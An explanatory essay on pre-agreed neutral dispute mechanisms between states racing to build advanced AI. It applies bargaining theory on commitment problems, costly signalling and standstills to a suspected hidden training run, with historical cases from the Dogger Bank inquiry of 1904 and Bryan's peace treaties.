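# Neutral dispute mechanisms agreed in advance between AI rivals, and whether they are believed

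## Neutral dispute mechanisms and why rivals distrust promises

A neutral dispute mechanism is a procedure by which rivals hand a dispute, or a question of fact within it, to a third party. States have used such procedures for frontier incidents, sunk ships, river water and weapons inspections, often agreeing on them years before any dispute arose. States or companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do the same.

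Suppose two states lead the field in AI, and a treaty forbids both from secretly training systems above a certain size. The treaty also names a neutral body to rule on alleged breaches. One state's intelligence service notices a remote data centre drawing far more power than its declared business would need, and suspects a hidden training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The accused government denies this and offers to let the neutral body look. If the denial is true, the offer settles the matter with little trouble. If it is false, the run continues during the proceedings, and by the time the accuser wins a ruling, it may no longer be able to restrain its rival. Whether the accuser should accept the offer depends on what the neutral body can do and what the accused gains from the delay.

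### From good offices to a court judgment

The Charter of the United Nations obliges member states to settle their disputes peacefully but prescribes no method, as the Peace Palace Library explains. Article 33 lists several methods and leaves the choice to the parties. Lawyers usually sort these methods into two groups, which Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Key facts checklists* give as diplomatic means (negotiation, mediation, inquiry and conciliation) and legal means (arbitration and judgment by a court). In practice, the two groups differ in how far the parties bind themselves to accept the third party's view.

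Good offices bind the rivals least. A third party, such as a friendly government or the UN Secretary-General, offers a channel through which the two sides can resume talking. According to a 1992 United Nations handbook on the peaceful settlement of disputes, the offer has no effect until every party accepts it. The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, the Hague treaty that codified most of these procedures, gives the third party a small protection, since neither side may treat the offer as an unfriendly act, even after fighting has begun.

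A commission of inquiry is a panel that establishes facts and leaves the parties to decide what to do about them. It can hear witnesses, read documents and visit sites, although visits need the parties' consent, according to the United Nations handbook. Its report normally binds nobody, but the parties can change that. Under an annex to the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, certain findings of fact are conclusive unless the parties agree otherwise. In an older naval case, the *Tiger*, the two governments promised beforehand to be bound by the commission's recommendations.

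Mediation is no more legally binding than an ordinary inquiry, but a mediator is more involved in the dispute, carrying messages and proposing terms that the parties may refuse. The 1907 Convention gives mediation "exclusively the character of advice" and ends the mediator's role as soon as either party, or the mediator, declares that the proposals have failed. It also recommends a less familiar variant in which each side picks another state to negotiate for it, and the disputing states stop discussing the matter directly for up to thirty days.

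In arbitration, the parties choose the arbitrators and frame the question, but they give up control of the outcome by agreeing to treat the decision, called the award, as binding. A court judgment is also binding, but the court's judges are already in place, so a party cannot stall by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, still needs the consent of both states, which they can give years ahead in a treaty. The United States and Iran had done so in a protocol on diplomatic relations, and the Court relied on it when it took up the seizure of the American embassy staff in Tehran. The Court also held that the Secretary-General's efforts to calm the crisis did not prevent it from hearing the case. This rule would be useful for the suspected training run, because the accused could not use ongoing talks as a reason to postpone the hearing.

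"Binding" describes a legal duty in all of this. No police force stands behind an award between two great powers.

### What an advance agreement settles and what it leaves open

Rivals in a crisis will quarrel over who should judge them, and an advance agreement prevents that quarrel. According to the United Nations handbook, the 1907 Convention's default rule for commissions of inquiry is that each side names two members and those four choose a fifth. If they cannot agree, a third state that both sides accept chooses the fifth member. An agreement can also fix the rules of evidence, where the commission sits, how costs are shared, and a timetable. In 1915, Chile and Uruguay agreed that they would have six months after a commission reported to reach a settlement based on its conclusions, and that if they failed, the dispute would go to the Permanent Court of Arbitration at The Hague.

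Agreeing in advance also makes refusal more damaging. A government can turn down a mediator's improvised proposal without breaking a promise, but if it blocks a commission it has already accepted, it publicly breaks its word, and other states may reasonably ask what it is hiding. A forum that both sides expect to use may even change how much they arm in the meantime.

Much depends on who may start the procedure. Some treaties let one party invoke a permanent commission alone; the United Nations handbook gives the Pact of Bogotá of 1948, between American states, as an example. Others require both parties to consent when a dispute arises, as the treaty of September 1914 between the United States and Britain did. A mutual-consent requirement gives the accuser in the training-run case almost no help, because a state with something to hide can refuse consent.

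The wording of the 1907 Convention also leaves loopholes. Its parties promised to try good offices or mediation only "as far as circumstances allow", and recommended commissions of inquiry only for disputes that involve neither honour nor vital interests. A government could plausibly claim that its most advanced AI project is a vital interest. Even with tighter wording, its consent would be needed again when inspectors ask to enter a building or when an award requires it to switch something off.

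A mechanism can also go unused after it is created. In 1949 the UN General Assembly created a Panel for Inquiry and Conciliation, a list of people whom disputing states could call on. According to the handbook, nobody had ever used it. A later register of fact-finding experts received 189 nominations from 42 governments and was last revised in 1970.

### Why a settlement that suits both can still fail

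Third-party settlement would be a minor convenience if rivals could always find a bargain by themselves. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes cannot. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some division of the disputed goods that gives each side more than it can expect from fighting. Fearon argued that this holds under very broad conditions, even when both governments are selfish and well advised. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from reaching that division, and he found two persuasive answers. (He considered a third, that some goods cannot be divided, and thought it weaker; Powell later argued that such cases are really commitment problems as well.)

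One answer is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a motive to exaggerate. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and a better idea of what its own reformed army could do. If the Russians had known as much, they might have conceded more. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and proving them would have meant disclosing the plan of attack.

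An AI developer is in a similar position. Rivals have little reason to believe an unsupported claim about what its newest system can do, and a full demonstration may reveal the methods behind it. A neutral inspector could in principle help by confirming a single fact, such as that no run above the agreed size took place at a site, without revealing anything else. Inquiry is therefore the form of third-party help best suited to this problem.

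Better information can also make war more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) illustrates this with the approach to the Second World War. Britain made concessions to Hitler during the years it was unsure of his aims. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew confident that it faced an adversary it was not willing to satisfy, and then it fought. An inquiry that confirms the accuser's suspicion about a data centre could likewise make war more likely.

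The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This happens above all when power is shifting. The side growing stronger would like to promise moderation and its rival would like to believe it, but both can see that the stronger side will have every reason to demand better terms once it is ahead.

In an example built on Powell's model, two rivals share something worth 100 units a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, leaving 80 a year for the winner and nothing for the loser. The declining side would have a 0.6 probability of winning a war today, but only 0.2 from next year on.

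If it fights now, the declining side can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year, and the rising side 0.4 × 80 = 32. A permanent split of 55 to 45 would be better for both. But from next year the rising side could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 from a war, so it will no longer accept 45. It will insist on at least 64, which leaves the declining side with 36 at most. Even if the rising side hands over the entire 100 this year to buy peace, the declining side does worse by waiting:

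| What the declining side gets | This year | Each later year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fights now | 48 | 48 | 480 |
| It waits, and takes everything this year | 100 | 36 | 424 |
| Both sides keep a 55–45 split | 55 | 55 | 550 |

By the sixth year, fighting has yielded more in total than waiting. A government that cares only about the next election might still wait, but one that thinks in decades would not. Let Δ be the shift in the probability of winning and *d* the fraction that war destroys. Powell shows that the declining side prefers to fight whenever Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, provided that it values the future almost as much as the present. Here 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which exceeds 0.2. If the declining side's chance fell only to 0.45, the rising side could claim no more than 44 next year, leaving the declining side 56 and no reason to fight. Powell concludes that bargains fail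 when shifts are large and rapid. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* derives a broader condition, under which relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war.

The problem in the example arises even though both sides know all the numbers and would prefer the 55–45 split to war. Fearon also stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It need not fear a later attack, a point that popular accounts of preventive war get wrong.

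An arbitrator could award the 55–45 split today, and both sides would welcome it. Next year the rising side would be giving up 64 − 45 = 19 units a year by honouring the award. However fair and well informed the arbitrator is, the award will hold only if the rising side would lose at least that much by refusing it, through sanctions, reduced trade or damaged alliances.

Powell adds that when striking first brings a large advantage, a state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so deciding to bargain shifts power towards the opponent. An accuser that agrees to wait for a ruling takes that risk.

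According to Fearon, one way out is for the rising side to give away part of its new strength. European powers did this in earlier centuries by allowing their rivals matching gains when they acquired territory, a practice known as "compensation". The leader in AI could similarly share computing capacity or finished systems, if it were willing.

### What mobilisation means in an AI race

Mobilisation is preparation that soon improves a side's chance of winning and is slow or costly to reverse. The classic case is an army calling up its reserves. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use troop movements to illustrate how the expense of mobilising can show other governments that a state is serious, while the troops improve its position if fighting starts. The 1907 Convention expressly allows mobilisation to continue during mediation unless the parties decide otherwise.

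Three kinds of activity in an AI race fit the definition, though not equally well.

Computing capacity is the most visible part of an AI programme. Data centres and their power supply take a long time to build, and no owner will dismantle them lightly. But they also serve ordinary customers, so a new one is weak evidence of its owner's intentions. Vaynman and Volpe, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, stress that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. An inspector would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

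A frontier training run, one intended to produce a system at or beyond the current best, is closer to an army on the move, though it is easier to stop in one respect because the operator can pause the computation and resume later from a saved copy. Nobody can undo a completed run, because the finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide. A standstill, a duty to freeze preparations while a third party decides the dispute, therefore has most of its value before the run ends.

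Handing research to AI systems may shift power fastest. Once AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors, an early lead can compound, which Patell and Guest mention as one way a small advantage could become much larger. This shift is also the hardest of the three to see from outside, since the same machines in the same buildings may be answering customers' questions or improving the next model.

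In the numerical example, these activities determine Δ and how soon it arrives. A six-month procedure may be quick enough for a dispute over a data centre still under construction, but it is too slow for a training run with two months left unless it comes with a standstill.

### The fear of a decisive lead

Some analysts expect AI to produce an extreme version of the shift in the example. Their argument starts from the possibility of a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Patell and Guest define as one state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A state with far better AI than its rivals might design new weapons, disable their computer networks or find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. The rivals' survival would then depend on what that state chose to do. Patell and Guest call the worst case "trampling", the use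 of such an advantage to threaten another country's survival.

A government that sees this coming faces the declining side's problem, because promises made now will not bind the leader once it can ignore everyone else. Costs that look heavy today may also look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer. The government may therefore prefer to act early, through sabotage, a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, a military strike. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to this situation and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem.

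The leader in an AI race has reasons not to slow down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Both are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. When the countries believe the reward for arriving first exceeds the risk of rushing, they can end up where neither gains by slowing down alone, although both would gain by slowing down together.

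Analysts disagree sharply about how much of this to believe. Fearon, whose theory supplies the logic, is among the doubters. In his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys, randomised movements and systems kept off networks. If he is right, the losing side in an AI race keeps its deterrent, Δ stays modest where survival is at stake, and little of the case for striking early remains. Patell and Guest also think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. They note that writers who take preventive conflict seriously differ dramatically on how likely it is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues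 at the low end.

Governments act on what they believe, so doubts about feasibility do not settle the matter. Mueller, in the same collection, points out that fear of a disarming first strike may provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Kreps sees the main danger in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when each side guesses at the other's progress. Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the hazard. The usefulness of a neutral inquiry depends heavily on who is right. An inspector can dispel a false alarm by reporting that a rival is nowhere near a decisive capability, but can only confirm a true one. On Kreps's account, false alarms are a large part of the problem.

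However, the standard a mechanism has to meet may be lower than the extreme case implies. Patell and Guest note that a real adversary will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether its rival is on course to get one, and whether the rival would abuse it. The adversary may also expect to catch up in time. Such a government can do without a permanent guarantee if it is confident enough, for long enough, that attacking now is the worse gamble.

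## How a promise made after mobilisation is judged

A government deciding whether to attack a rival can choose to wait without being certain that the rival will keep its promise. How confident it needs to be depends on what it would lose by being wrong.

### The chance that makes waiting worthwhile

Let P be what waiting is worth to this government, the receiver of the promise, if the promiser keeps its word. Let L be what waiting is worth if the promiser breaks it, and A the value of acting now, for instance through sabotage or a military strike. In most crises P is the largest of these and L the smallest. If *p* is the chance that the promiser keeps its word, waiting is worth *p*P + (1 − *p*)L on average, and this exceeds A only when

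*p* > (A − L) / (P − L)

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule, with P fixed at 100.

| Situation | A | L | Waiting pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has not mobilised | 50 | 40 | 17% |
| The rival has mobilised | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| The rival stopped mobilising halfway | 50 | 20 | 38% |
| The rival has mobilised, and acting now is harder too | 30 | 0 | 30% |

Before the rival mobilises, a one-in-six chance of good faith is enough for the receiver to wait, because trusting a false promise leaves it only 10 worse off than acting at once. If mobilisation wipes out L, the required chance triples to 50 per cent, even if the same leader makes the same promise in the same words. If mobilisation also spoils the receiver's own attack, the requirement drops to 30 per cent because the alternative to waiting has got worse, even though the receiver trusts its rival no more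 than before.

For the suspected training run, L is what the accuser has left if the run finishes while the neutral body is still hearing evidence. An inspector who would report a breach within days raises L, because the accuser could still act in time. The accuser can also raise L by mobilising in reply, but its rival must then make the same calculation about the accuser's promises.

The promise may do little to change *p*. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is sincere. If sincere and insincere governments would both make the promise, hearing it leaves the estimate at 30 per cent. If the rival also does something that sincere governments would do 80 per cent of the time and insincere ones only 20 per cent, the estimate rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63 per cent, which is enough even against a mobilised rival. Such an act is a costly signal, one that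 a side intending to cheat would lose too much by imitating. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that the signal depends on what a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, and an honest sender may lose nothing.

### What mobilisation proves

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as voters' anger over a broken public commitment. They can also sink costs by doing something that is expensive at once, whatever happens later, and Fearon's example is mobilising troops.

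Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation is both a sunk cost and a military advantage. The state cannot recover the money it spent, but having an army near the border improves its odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

In Slantchev's model, one state holds a territory that another may want, without knowing how much the other wants it. Each side chooses how far to mobilise, and the balance between their forces determines who is likely to win. In one example, the holder values the territory at 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the most the challenger could value it. Before mobilising, the holder would rather hand the territory over and get 0, because even the best war it could fight would be worth −0.02 to it. But if it first spends 0.37 on mobilisation, giving way leaves it with −0.37 and fighting with about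 −0.05, so it now prefers to fight. The 0.37 is lost whichever it chooses. If the holder knows that the challenger values the territory at 0.5, it can mobilise this much and the challenger will give up without a fight.

This result does not hold when the holder does not know the challenger's valuation. In the same example, the holder then mobilises only 0.25, which is enough to stop it from backing down but does not deter a moderately determined challenger. War follows in 19 per cent of all cases, and in 30 per cent of those in which the challenger mobilises. By that point, both sides know that each other's threats are fully credible.

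Slantchev also found that crises which end peacefully can involve more mobilisation than those which end in war, since a large enough force may persuade the other side to give way. Mobilisation therefore does not prove that a government wants war, and Slantchev notes that a rival may be unable to tell whether it is a warning or a preparation for war. But a government that mobilises and then offers arbitration has made fighting more attractive to itself, because if the award goes against it, its forces will be ready and already paid for.

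### Why restraint is harder to prove than resolve

A government that wants to look determined can spend money on troops, which are a good investment if it will use them when challenged and a waste if it will back down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls such spending a reducible cost, which the sender pays at once but can later offset by doing what it said it would do. Yoder points out that the costs of military signals of resolve are usually reducible.

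The same reasoning weakens a promise of restraint. A government that plans to cheat has at least as much use for a mobilised army, or a half-finished training run, as one that plans to keep its word, so paying for either is no evidence that the promise is sincere. Restraint also tends to be risky for honest governments, because a state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to others. Yoder argues that honest states therefore hesitate to make large gestures, while dishonest ones can easily copy small ones.

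Shifting power makes this worse. A rising state has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it intends later, because good behaviour keeps its rivals from acting against it. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers in the early 2000s found China's intentions hard to read. China's cooperation with American-led institutions was equally consistent with benign aims and with waiting until it was stronger. A rising state's threats are easier to believe, however, since a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is stronger.

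A promiser can also misrepresent the purpose of its preparations. In the 1930s Nazi Germany reassured Britain and France by presenting its aggression as the reunification of ethnic Germans, a limited aim that they might tolerate. An AI developer could similarly attribute the power consumption of a hidden training run to customer demand.

Threats depend on reassurance. Yoder cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target also believes "and if you do I won't". A mobilised state that offers arbitration has to convince its rival of both the threat and the promise, but its troops make only the threat more credible.

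Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, shows that diplomatic statements can change beliefs about an adversary's intentions, even when making them carries no direct penalty, if a threatened state can respond by building arms, seeking allies or striking first. A government that makes hostile statements risks provoking those responses, which gives its rival some reason to believe them. This reasoning offers less support for believing a conciliatory statement made after mobilisation, because a government that wanted its rival to wait while it finished preparing would say the same thing.

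### A concession that a cheater could not afford

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that trustworthy states can still reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Taking such a risk is then some evidence of a state's good intentions.

Suppose a concession costs a cooperator *c* and a cheater *k*. Being believed is worth *b* to the cooperator, who wants lasting peace, and *g* to the cheater, who wants time or an unprepared victim. The concession fully separates the two when

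*c* < *b* and *k* > *g*

so that a cooperator gains by making it and a cheater loses. If *k* is smaller than *g*, cheaters will make the concession too, and the receiver learns little. If *c* is larger than *b*, nobody will make it. Mobilisation raises *g*, because a few more weeks of calm are worth a great deal to a cheater who is nearly ready. A concession that would have been convincing a year earlier may therefore be too small.

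Kydd's model has two rounds, and the stakes in the first can be lower or higher. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents it with the following payoffs. "Cheats" here means any refusal to cooperate, including one made out of fear.

| Payoff to | Both cooperate | It cheats, the other cooperates | Both cheat | It cooperates, the other cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
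| A cheater | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

These payoffs apply unchanged in the second round and are multiplied by a weight, α, in the first. Each side initially believes that the other is a cooperator with probability *t*. Suppose that cooperators cooperate in the first round and trust only those who did the same. A cheater who exploits its rival in the first round earns 2α*t* on average and nothing in the second. If it cooperates first and exploits its rival in the second round, it earns α(2*t* − 1) + 2*t* on average. It will therefore cheat immediately if α is greater than 2*t*.

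Cooperating in the first round gives the cooperator α(3*t* − 1) + 2*t*, while holding back gives it α*t*. When *t* is below one half, it will risk cooperating if α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). With *t* at one third, the first round therefore separates the two types if α is between about 0.67 and 2. With *t* at one tenth, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25.

A suitable weight exists for any *t* above zero, however small. According to Yoder and Haynes, Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that genuine security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range of suitable weights becomes very narrow when trust is low, and governments cannot measure α or *t*. The method also needs time for a modest first exchange before the important one. Rivals who begin years before a crisis can work up from sharing incident reports to allowing inspections. An accuser facing a training run with two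 months left may have no time for a second round.

### Four tests of a late promise

A receiver can first ask whether the promiser has halted its preparations or reversed them. A halt keeps L from falling further, while a reversal restores it and, in the earlier illustration, brings the requirement from 50 per cent back to 17. In July 1914 the Tsar pledged that his troops would make no provocative move while talks continued, but Russian mobilisation went on. Argentina and Chile, by contrast, agreed in 1979 to withdraw forces. Pausing a training run falls between these two cases. It protects the accuser while it lasts, but a cheater gives up little by pausing unless it also hands its saved copy to the neutral body.

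The receiver must also be able to observe the halt. An honest government that stops work in secret gives up part of its advantage and gets no credit for it. Continuous observation also gives the receiver early warning of a breach, which leaves it more time to respond and so raises L. It also helps if both sides see the same evidence. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) conclude in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. A referee's report that both governments read could reveal a private suspicion to the other side, which can then answer it.

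A sincere promise can still fail if the promiser does not control its own forces. Commanders may follow plans that are hard to interrupt, allies may act on their own, and a government may not know everything its AI companies are running. If the receiver thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a leader is sincere and a 60 per cent chance that the leader can enforce the promise, and treats the two as independent, *p* is 48 per cent, just short of the 50 per cent needed against a mobilised rival. Detailed orders and named sites help because outsiders can check whether the people in charge obeyed.

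The last test is what penalty the promiser would face for breaking the promise. Leaders who abandon a threat may face public anger, but Yoder reports experiments in which the equivalent penalty for breaking an assurance was weaker or absent. Voters who distrust the rival may not mind if a promise to it is broken. Allies might object if they worry that promises to them are equally unreliable, but their objection matters only if the promiser needs them.

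A promiser can make up for this by getting others to rely on its word. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows that a leader's bare statement that they intend to cooperate can be believable when firms make sufficiently costly adjustments because they expect cooperation. Breaking the promise would then hurt those firms, which matters to a leader who depends on their support.

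Membership of an international institution can also increase what a state gives up or risks by making a promise. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, connects institutions to both halves of Fearon's distinction, since they may bind their members or serve as costly signals. Timing matters for both. A state that accepts a referee before any dispute exists risks an adverse ruling on matters it cannot foresee, whereas one that accepts a referee after mobilising gives up little if it is allowed to keep preparing during the hearings.

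A deposit held by the referee would be a more direct penalty. The promiser would get it back by complying and forfeit it otherwise, which would make it a reducible cost that favours restraint. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that improved credibility even when they were low, but that result is about signals in general and may not carry over to a promise between mobilised rivals.

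### When leaders misread the signal

This assumes that leaders draw sensible conclusions from what they see, and there is good evidence that people often do not. Quek found that low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones for three of the four kinds of cost he tested, and he observes that policymakers rarely mention sunk costs when explaining their actions. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of negativity bias among Americans, found that benign and hostile signals of equal strength affect people's inferences differently. If hostile acts weigh more heavily, a withdrawal will not cancel the impression left by a mobilisation of the same size.

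The most direct evidence comes from Yoder and Haynes, who had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money. Each player knew their own type and the odds that the other was a cooperator (one in three, one in two or two in three). After the first round, they guessed the other's type and said how confident they were. For 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and stakes, the model predicted that two cooperators would always cooperate in the second round. Even with the most favourable odds, they did so at most 54 per cent of the time at any level of stakes. With the lowest odds, 60 to 80 per cent of such pairs failed to cooperate at the intermediate stakes that should have suited them best.

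Much of the failure came from excessive suspicion. Where cooperating first was the rational choice, 43 per cent of cooperators refused. Those who refused guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who took the risk. In one condition with favourable odds, players who cooperated in the first round earned an average of $0.91 over the game, while those who refused earned $0.65.

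Even so, the players responded to the signals in the direction Kydd predicted. Cheaters imitated cooperators less often as the first-round stakes rose, and cooperators sent nearly 85 per cent of the cooperative signals at the highest stakes, compared with fewer than 60 per cent at the lowest. Players' trust also rose more when a cooperative gesture put more at stake. Yoder and Haynes suggest that experienced policymakers might come closer to the model than students did. A government should probably assume that its rival will be less reassured by a concession than a perfectly rational observer would be, and make the concession larger than the theory requires.

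A standstill has an advantage over gestures that work only by changing minds, because it can work even if the leader still distrusts the promiser. Suppose the evidence justifies a 40 per cent chance that the promise will hold, but a suspicious leader puts it at 20. The leader will attack if L is 0 but wait if L is 40, since 20 per cent is above the 17 per cent then required. The leader only has to believe the inspectors who report that the preparations have stopped.

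## Inquiry and cooling-off: Dogger Bank 1904 to the Greek–Bulgarian border 1925

The first commission of inquiry under the Hague rules worked without a standstill or inspectors. While it heard witnesses in Paris, the fleet whose gunfire it was investigating was sailing to war in the Far East.

### Twelve minutes of gunfire in the North Sea

In October 1904 Russia was fighting Japan and had ordered its Baltic Fleet to sail round the world to join the war. Russian agents kept warning the fleet's commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, that Japanese torpedo boats might attack him in European waters. The commission of inquiry later described what these warnings led to in a report, which Ambassador Choate forwarded to Washington from the American embassy in London (Choate 1905, *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*).

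On the evening of 21 October the Russian transport *Kamchatka*, which had fallen behind the fleet with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish ship and some other vessels, then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. Rozhestvensky calculated that these attackers could catch up with his own division at about one in the morning. At about that hour the division came upon some thirty trawlers from Hull, fishing near the Dogger Bank. Another Russian division had already passed them, lit one up with a searchlight and seen that they were harmless. The trawlers' leader sent up a green rocket, a routine signal telling the others which side to trawl on. Russian lookouts then thought they saw a torpedo boat nearly two nautical miles away.

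The Russians fired for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler and damaged five more. They also hit their own cruiser *Aurora*. The commissioners suspected that lookouts had mistaken the *Aurora* for a torpedo boat before the firing began. The division then sailed on.

Crowds protested in Trafalgar Square. According to British Sea Fishing's *The Dogger Bank Incident*, a popular account, the Home Fleet prepared for action and other British warships shadowed the Russians towards the Atlantic. The Russian fleet stopped at Vigo in Spain and left behind the officers thought to be responsible. Russia agreed to an independent inquiry.

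Britain and Russia set the terms of the inquiry in the UK Government's *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), signed on 25 November, five weeks after the shooting. They took the procedure from the Hague Convention of 1899, the forerunner of the 1907 treaty. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each appointed a senior naval officer. Those four were to choose a fifth member, and the Emperor of Austria would choose if they could not agree. The fifth was Admiral Spaun, whose view would be final if the others divided equally (Manawatu Herald, 1905).

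The 1899 Convention, like its successor, did not recommend an inquiry where honour was at stake. A foreign navy had just killed British fishermen in the North Sea, and much of the British public would have said that honour was involved. The governments also asked the commission not only to establish the facts but to decide where responsibility lay and how much blame anyone deserved. But they did not promise to accept its answer, and each agreed to supply evidence only as far as it found possible.

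Admiral Fournier, the French president of the commission, read the report in Paris on 26 February 1905, according to *Cable News*, a press report of the time. All five commissioners agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats, that the firing was unjustifiable and that Rozhestvensky was responsible for it. They also regretted that, while passing through the Strait of Dover, he had not told the authorities that boats behind him needed help. The Russian commissioner dissented and insisted that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent.

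The report's closing paragraph said that none of this cast "any discredit upon the military qualities or the humanity" of the admiral or his men. *North Sea Commission* (1905), in the Gisborne Times, said the commission had been noticeably lenient with Russia in order to end the matter quietly. Russia paid compensation, which histories usually put at about £65,000.

### Why both governments could afford to wait

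The danger of war had receded months before Fournier read out the findings. The agreement to hold an inquiry, together with Russia's visible gesture at Vigo, had calmed the crisis.

Neither government had much to gain from fighting. Russia was already at war with Japan and could hardly take on the world's largest navy as well. Britain wanted redress for the fishermen, which it could get without a war. Britain also stood to lose little by waiting, because Russia had mobilised its fleet against Japan and each day at sea took the ships further from British ports. In the terms of the earlier table, L stayed close to A, so Britain could wait even if it thought Russian good faith unlikely.

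The dispute also suited an inquiry because it was mostly about whether torpedo boats had been present, and the answer required neither side to change its policy. Russia could describe the shooting as one officer's error on a dark night. If the Russian government had ordered the attack, establishing the facts would have made matters worse. An inquiry between AI rivals might do the same if it confirmed a hidden training run.

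Lebow (1978) argues in *Accidentes y crisis*, the Spanish translation of an article for the US Naval War College, that genuine accidents very rarely become international crises, although states may mistake an accident for a deliberate provocation. If he is right, Dogger Bank was easier to resolve than it appeared with fleets at sea, and the two governments might have settled it without a commission. But the British government needed to offer an angry public something other than war, and an inquiry with a British admiral on the panel served that purpose well.

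States have rarely used the procedure since, and for similar disputes. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five reports, from 1905, 1912, 1918, 1922 and 1962, and all concern ships.

Britain and Russia could draw on the Hague procedure, but they still needed five weeks to agree on the terms and three more months to get a report. More hostile governments might never have agreed.

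### Bryan's year of inquiry

William Jennings Bryan, who became US secretary of state in 1913, wanted the commission of inquiry to be set up before a dispute arose. He presented his plan to foreign diplomats in Washington that April, and El Salvador signed the first treaty on 7 August. The Commoner (1914), a newspaper Bryan had founded, set out the principles he would not give up in negotiations.

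Each treaty was between the United States and one other country, and created a commission of five. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two governments agreed on the fifth member. If diplomacy failed, the dispute went to the commission, which had to report within a year of declaring its investigation open, unless both parties agreed to extend the deadline. In the treaty with Portugal, which the US State Department published, the two governments promised "not to declare war or begin hostilities" until the commission had submitted its report, after which each was free to act as it chose.

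Bryan accepted this freedom to cover every kind of dispute. The existing arbitration treaties excluded questions of vital interest, independence and honour, the questions most likely to lead to war. He reasoned that governments would let a commission investigate even these if they did not have to obey it. He also expected a year's delay to calm tempers and help separate questions of fact from questions of honour. The plan also had a domestic advantage, because the Senate had to approve each arbitration but would need to approve the inquiry procedure only once.

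The details varied, as Bryan explained in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, printed in The Commoner's *The Twenty Peace Treaties*. In most of the treaties the commission could offer to investigate without waiting for a request, but in those with Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Chile, one of the parties had to ask. Italy also kept the right to withhold documents and access if they conflicted with its laws or the "supreme interests" of the state. Any government with a secret weapons programme would want the same reservation. Chile's treaty added six months for further negotiation after the report.

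By 24 July 1914, 34 governments had accepted the plan in principle, including all six great powers of Europe. Twenty-one had signed a treaty, but Italy was the only great power among them. Britain and France signed on 15 September, when both were already at war. The French treaty took effect after France and the United States exchanged ratifications on 22 January 1915 (US State Department 1914). Russia signed in October 1914. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Japan never signed, and Japan was not on Bryan's list of governments that had accepted the principle.

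More signatures would not have kept the peace in Europe in the summer of 1914. The United States was a party to every treaty, so none of them obliged Germany and Russia to wait before attacking each other. The governments that offered arbitration that July had made no such promise.

### The clause that froze armaments

A year without fighting favours the side that can make better use of it. Bryan's first five treaties (with El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Honduras and Nicaragua) contained an early standstill clause, in which the parties agreed "not to increase their military or naval programs" while the commission was at work. Bryan explained that his government had suggested the clause because other nations might object to a year's investigation if a rival could use the time to prepare for war.

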